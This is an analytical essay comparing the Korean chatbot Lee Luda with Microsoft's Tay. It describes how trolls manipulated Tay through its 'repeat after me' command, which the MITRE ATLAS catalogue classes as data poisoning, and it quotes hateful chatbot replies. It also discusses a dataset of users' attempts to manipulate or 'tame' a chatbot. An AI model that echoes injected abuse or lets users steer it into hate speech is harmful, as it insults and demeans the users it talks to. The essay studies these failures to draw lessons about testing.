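The company tested the new version from 4 to 23 October 2022 and reported that 99.56 percent of a random sample of replies were safe, against a target of 99 percent. About one reply in 227 was therefore unsafe. The company also counted users who had more than 300 conversations on their first day. If it meant 300 replies, such a user would have received at least one unsafe reply on average. The result was encouraging, but it gives little information about discrimination in particular, and there is no comparable figure for the first version to show how much safer the chatbot had become.

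Alongside the technical changes, Scatter Lab drew up an ethics checklist with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic organisations. In August 2022, the checklist replaced guidelines that the company had published early that year. Kim presented the final draft on 26 August at a forum held by the Ministry of Science and ICT. Cha reported in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* that the ministry wanted companies to regulate themselves and planned to publish checklists that others could use.

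Oh criticises the checklist for treating the affair as an engineering problem. In it, the company discusses data handling and model training, but does not reconsider the decision to make the chatbot a young woman or examine how users behaved towards her. It addresses sexual harassment in one vague sentence, saying it has "seriously considered" the issue. Oh also sees a contradiction between the opening, where the company calls Luda a "precious friend" and quotes grateful users, and the technical solutions that follow.

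The criticism is most convincing about harassment, because the persona affected how some users treated the chatbot and a better filter would not change that. It is less convincing about the discriminatory remarks, because a male Luda that chose replies the same way could also have said that lesbians were disgusting. Better data and testing were reasonable remedies for those. Oh studied the checklist and the company's public statements but did not compare the new chatbot with the old one.

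## Was Lee Luda a repeat of Microsoft's Tay?

Lee Luda was only partly a repeat of Tay. Both chatbots had the persona of a young woman, made hateful remarks and soon went offline. But Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the public while it was running, whereas Scatter Lab had apparently not yet trained Lee Luda on its users' conversations when it suspended the service. Luda's users could influence the replies they received themselves, but they did not train the chatbot to make hateful remarks.

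### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the chatbot was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and wanted to know whether a similar one would appeal to people in a very different culture. It said it had built in "a lot of filtering", studied how diverse groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it.

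Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in the roughly 16 hours it was online, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). A few hours after the launch, someone on the anonymous forum 4chan shared a link to the account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay soon tweeted that feminists should burn in hell and that Hitler would have done a better job than George W. Bush.

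Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He admitted a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, but did not say what the vulnerability was.

Tay's offensive tweets probably came largely from its "repeat after me" command, which made it post whatever text a user typed after those words. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which drew on a search of Tay's tweets, attributes many of the nastiest ones to this copying. Tay could have repeated an insult on command without learning from it, so its replies to other users would not have changed.

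Other tweets were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum reads this as a sign that Tay had picked up the trolls' language. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the incident as data poisoning, in which users skewed Tay's data with the repeat command and Tay then repeated abusive language to innocent users without prompting.

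That is possible, but neither source shows Tay learning a phrase from one user and later tweeting it to someone else. The Gervais answer could also have come from the material Microsoft used before the launch, which IEEE Spectrum says included anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians. On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review mentioned Taylor Swift's music in a tweet, and Tay replied with a crude remark about the singer and rape. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a "cult" and wrote "i love feminism now", which is odd if the trolls had taught it a consistent view.

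Copying therefore explains many of Tay's worst tweets, and learning from users explains an unknown share of the rest. The popular story that Twitter turned the chatbot into a Nazi within a day probably overstates how much Tay learned.

### Kim's reply to the comparison

Korean commentators had good reasons to compare Luda to Microsoft's Tay. Choi reported in Asia Economy that AI experts saw a resemblance, and recalled that white supremacists and misogynists had deliberately indoctrinated Tay. 구 (2021) pointed out in the magazine column *인간의 가장 친한 친구, ‘이루다’* that both chatbots were presented as women of about the same age, 19 and 20. Luda's users had also traded instructions on forums for making the chatbot a "sex slave", which looked rather like the 4chan campaign targeting Tay. The Korea Herald wrote in a subheading that people had "taught" Luda hate speech.

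Kim rejected the comparison on 8 January 2021. He said Luda would "not immediately apply" conversations with users to its learning. He admitted he did not know exactly how Microsoft had trained Tay, but thought it had learned directly from users. Scatter Lab would instead have people label examples to teach the model which language was acceptable. In Buaeri's report, Kim added that the abuse would help Luda recognise bad words as bad, "instead of blindly repeating" them.

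A user's messages to Luda steer its replies in that conversation. Learning after launch could affect every user, because it would change the model that scores the stored sentences or add sentences to the response database.

The user who got Luda to agree that feminism sucks had steered the conversation. Anyone else who asked about feminism that day would have started a separate conversation with the same model and the same database. Luda also had an "intimacy level" that rose when the conversation showed closeness. In one exchange printed by Cho and colleagues, a user threatened to quit unless the level went up, and a system message then showed an extra point. A user's influence may therefore have lasted beyond a single exchange, but there is no evidence that it reached other people.

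The dates also fit Kim's account. Scatter Lab closed the service more than two months before the deadline it had set for the first results of training on hostile messages. Kim was an interested party, and no outsider is known to have checked that the model stayed the same during those three weeks, but nothing in the record contradicts him.

Still, this was a poor defence of the chatbot's remarks. If users had not changed the model, someone who asked Luda about lesbians on the first day could have received the same answer as someone who asked on the last, and Scatter Lab could not blame trolls for its hostility. However, Kim was replying mainly to the controversy over sexual harassment, a day before Lee Jae-woong posted the screenshot about lesbians.

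Kim's word "immediately" also matters because the company intended to train Luda on its users' messages later. The labelers would then have been the main protection against a real repeat of Tay, but they could have read only a small fraction of 70 million chats.

Some later papers overlook this. Go and colleagues write in their introduction that Tay and Luda both learned the unethical expressions their users typed and had to close as a result. They cite no source, and the claim is almost certainly wrong about Luda. The mistake is easy to make because the two chatbots led to similar headlines and "it learned from trolls" was already the familiar explanation.

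### Did users provoke the remarks?

A more modest claim is that users provoked Luda's hostile replies. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) attribute the controversy to Luda's problematic answers when users tried to "tame" it or get past its limits. Their paper, *RICoTA*, presents a dataset for testing whether language models can recognise attempts to manipulate a chatbot. The data come from fan-forum screenshots that Cho and colleagues had already collected and labeled, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Choi, Jeong and colleagues dropped 30 of the 639 screenshots because the annotators could not agree on them.

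| User's apparent purpose | Screenshots | Share of 609 | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 300 | 49% | 0.622 |
| Technical test | 109 | 18% | 0.512 |
| Probing social issues | 70 | 11% | 0.762 |
| Dating simulation or taming | 59 | 10% | 0.558 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 8% | 0.547 |
| Seeking private information | 20 | 3% | 0.673 |

About half the users who posted these conversations were not testing the chatbot. A fifth (121 of the 609) were probing its views or trying out hate speech and harassment. Adding the "taming" conversations, many of which were sexual, brings the total to 180, still under a third.

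The agreement figures come from the original 639 screenshots, which three researchers labeled separately. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of cases in which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall kappa for purpose was 0.604. If the annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the final counts, they would agree about 30 percent of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.604 corresponds to about 72 percent agreement. That is respectable for judging strangers' motives, but two annotators would still disagree on more than one screenshot in four.

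GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did much worse when Choi and colleagues gave it the same task. It matched the human label for purpose in only 38 percent of cases, while a program that always answered "no test" would have scored 49 percent. GPT-4 tended to apply a test label where the annotators saw ordinary chat.

The label "hate speech or harassment" covers users who typed abuse, including sexual abuse, to see how Luda would react. Cho and colleagues' guidelines exclude conversations in which a user manipulated the chatbot into producing hate speech, so the 51 screenshots do not measure how often such manipulation succeeded.

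Even perfect labels would not show how often users provoked the remarks. That would require knowing the user's purpose behind each of Luda's hostile replies, and the researchers labeled purposes without publishing a count of hostile replies. Users also chose what to post. Suppose Luda made 1,000 hostile remarks, half of them provoked, and users posted 10 percent of the provoked remarks but only 2 percent of the others. The forum would then contain 50 provoked remarks and 10 unprovoked ones, so the provoked share would appear to be 83 percent instead of half. If shocked users were more likely to post than trolls, the forum would instead understate that share.

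The sample also ends on 8 January, before the most famous screenshot appeared. Even so, Luda raised controversial content first in some conversations, which suggests that provocation doesn't fully explain her remarks.

### How the two cases compare

| | Tay | Lee Luda |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hostile text | Users' messages copied on command, plus some replies from learning or earlier data | Sentences from private KakaoTalk chats |
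| Users' role | An organised campaign against a chatbot that could learn from it | Some deliberate provocation, with no known effect on other users |
| Warning beforehand | Twitter's reputation for abuse | Tay, and abuse of Scatter Lab's earlier services |
| Company's explanation | A coordinated attack and a critical oversight | A childlike AI with a lot to learn |
| What became of the product | Microsoft replaced it with Zo, which ran until 2019 | Scatter Lab relaunched it in 2022 as Luda 2.0 |

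Scatter Lab had a clearer warning than Microsoft did. Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce had been good, although critics thought it should still have expected trouble on Twitter. According to IEEE Spectrum, the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, argued that designers should always ask how somebody could use their product to hurt people. Scatter Lab launched Luda more than four years after Tay had become a standard example of a chatbot gone wrong. Kim knew the case well enough to discuss it, but drew a lesson about learning from users rather than the broader lesson that any chatbot talking to the public needs thorough testing for hateful replies, whatever their source.

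The companies' explanations were more alike than their chatbots. Both companies said that the remarks did not represent them, and in both cases some of the blame shifted to other people. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* cites Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph, who predicted that Microsoft would present Tay as a well-meaning experiment and start a debate about hateful Twitter users. Namgung Hoon's appeal to Korean society to reflect on itself also shifted blame, though he did not speak for Scatter Lab. Microsoft had the better excuse, since there was a campaign against Tay, and it also accepted responsibility more plainly.

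Microsoft made Zo safer by having it avoid politics and religion. If a user persisted, Zo could end the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye". This prevented some hateful replies but also rebuffed users who only wanted to talk about going to church. Scatter Lab instead kept the Luda character and changed the technology. The company now reports about 2 million users and more than a billion conversations in total, so the scandal did not ruin the product.

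### Does a developer's duty of care depend on live learning?

The best-developed ethical argument about Tay concerns software that learns, which Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, define as software that "changes its program in response to its interactions". They argue that ordinary software stays fixed after its release, so its developers can usually trace an error to the code and correct it. Learning software keeps changing, typically through a neural network that nobody fully understands, so its developers cannot be confident about what it will do next. The paper concludes that developers should therefore expect surprises, and that not knowing what a program will do does not excuse them.

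Miller and colleagues conclude that these developers owe the public extra care. They should control what the software first learns from, say openly what they do not know about it, and test and filter it more than other software. The paper also calls for better regulation, including something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people.

It also demands that people monitor such software, at least for the first day, so that the public never sees the offensive output. This was feasible for Tay. A person who checked one tweet every five seconds could check 12 a minute, so about eight people at a time could have kept up. Luda's 70 million chats in under 20 days come to more than 2,400 a minute. Checking them at the same rate would have taken about 200 people at a time, around the clock, and they would have been reading private conversations.

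Read literally, the definition excludes Luda, because its conversations were not changing its program. It would have applied once Scatter Lab began training on users' messages, as Kim planned. But most of the reasons behind the argument still apply to Luda. Its model was also a neural network, and with 100 million possible replies, nobody could predict which one would follow a given question. Miller and colleagues also criticise Tesla for trying out its Autopilot driving system on public roads without a similar review, even though they note that Autopilot did not learn in their sense.

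The lack of live learning arguably makes Scatter Lab's position worse than Microsoft's. Tay could change within hours of its release, however thoroughly Microsoft had tested it. Luda was much the same chatbot in testing as after release, so its answers to a few hundred questions about lesbians, disabled people and Black people would have been a fair guide to what it later told the public. A few employees could have run that test in a day.
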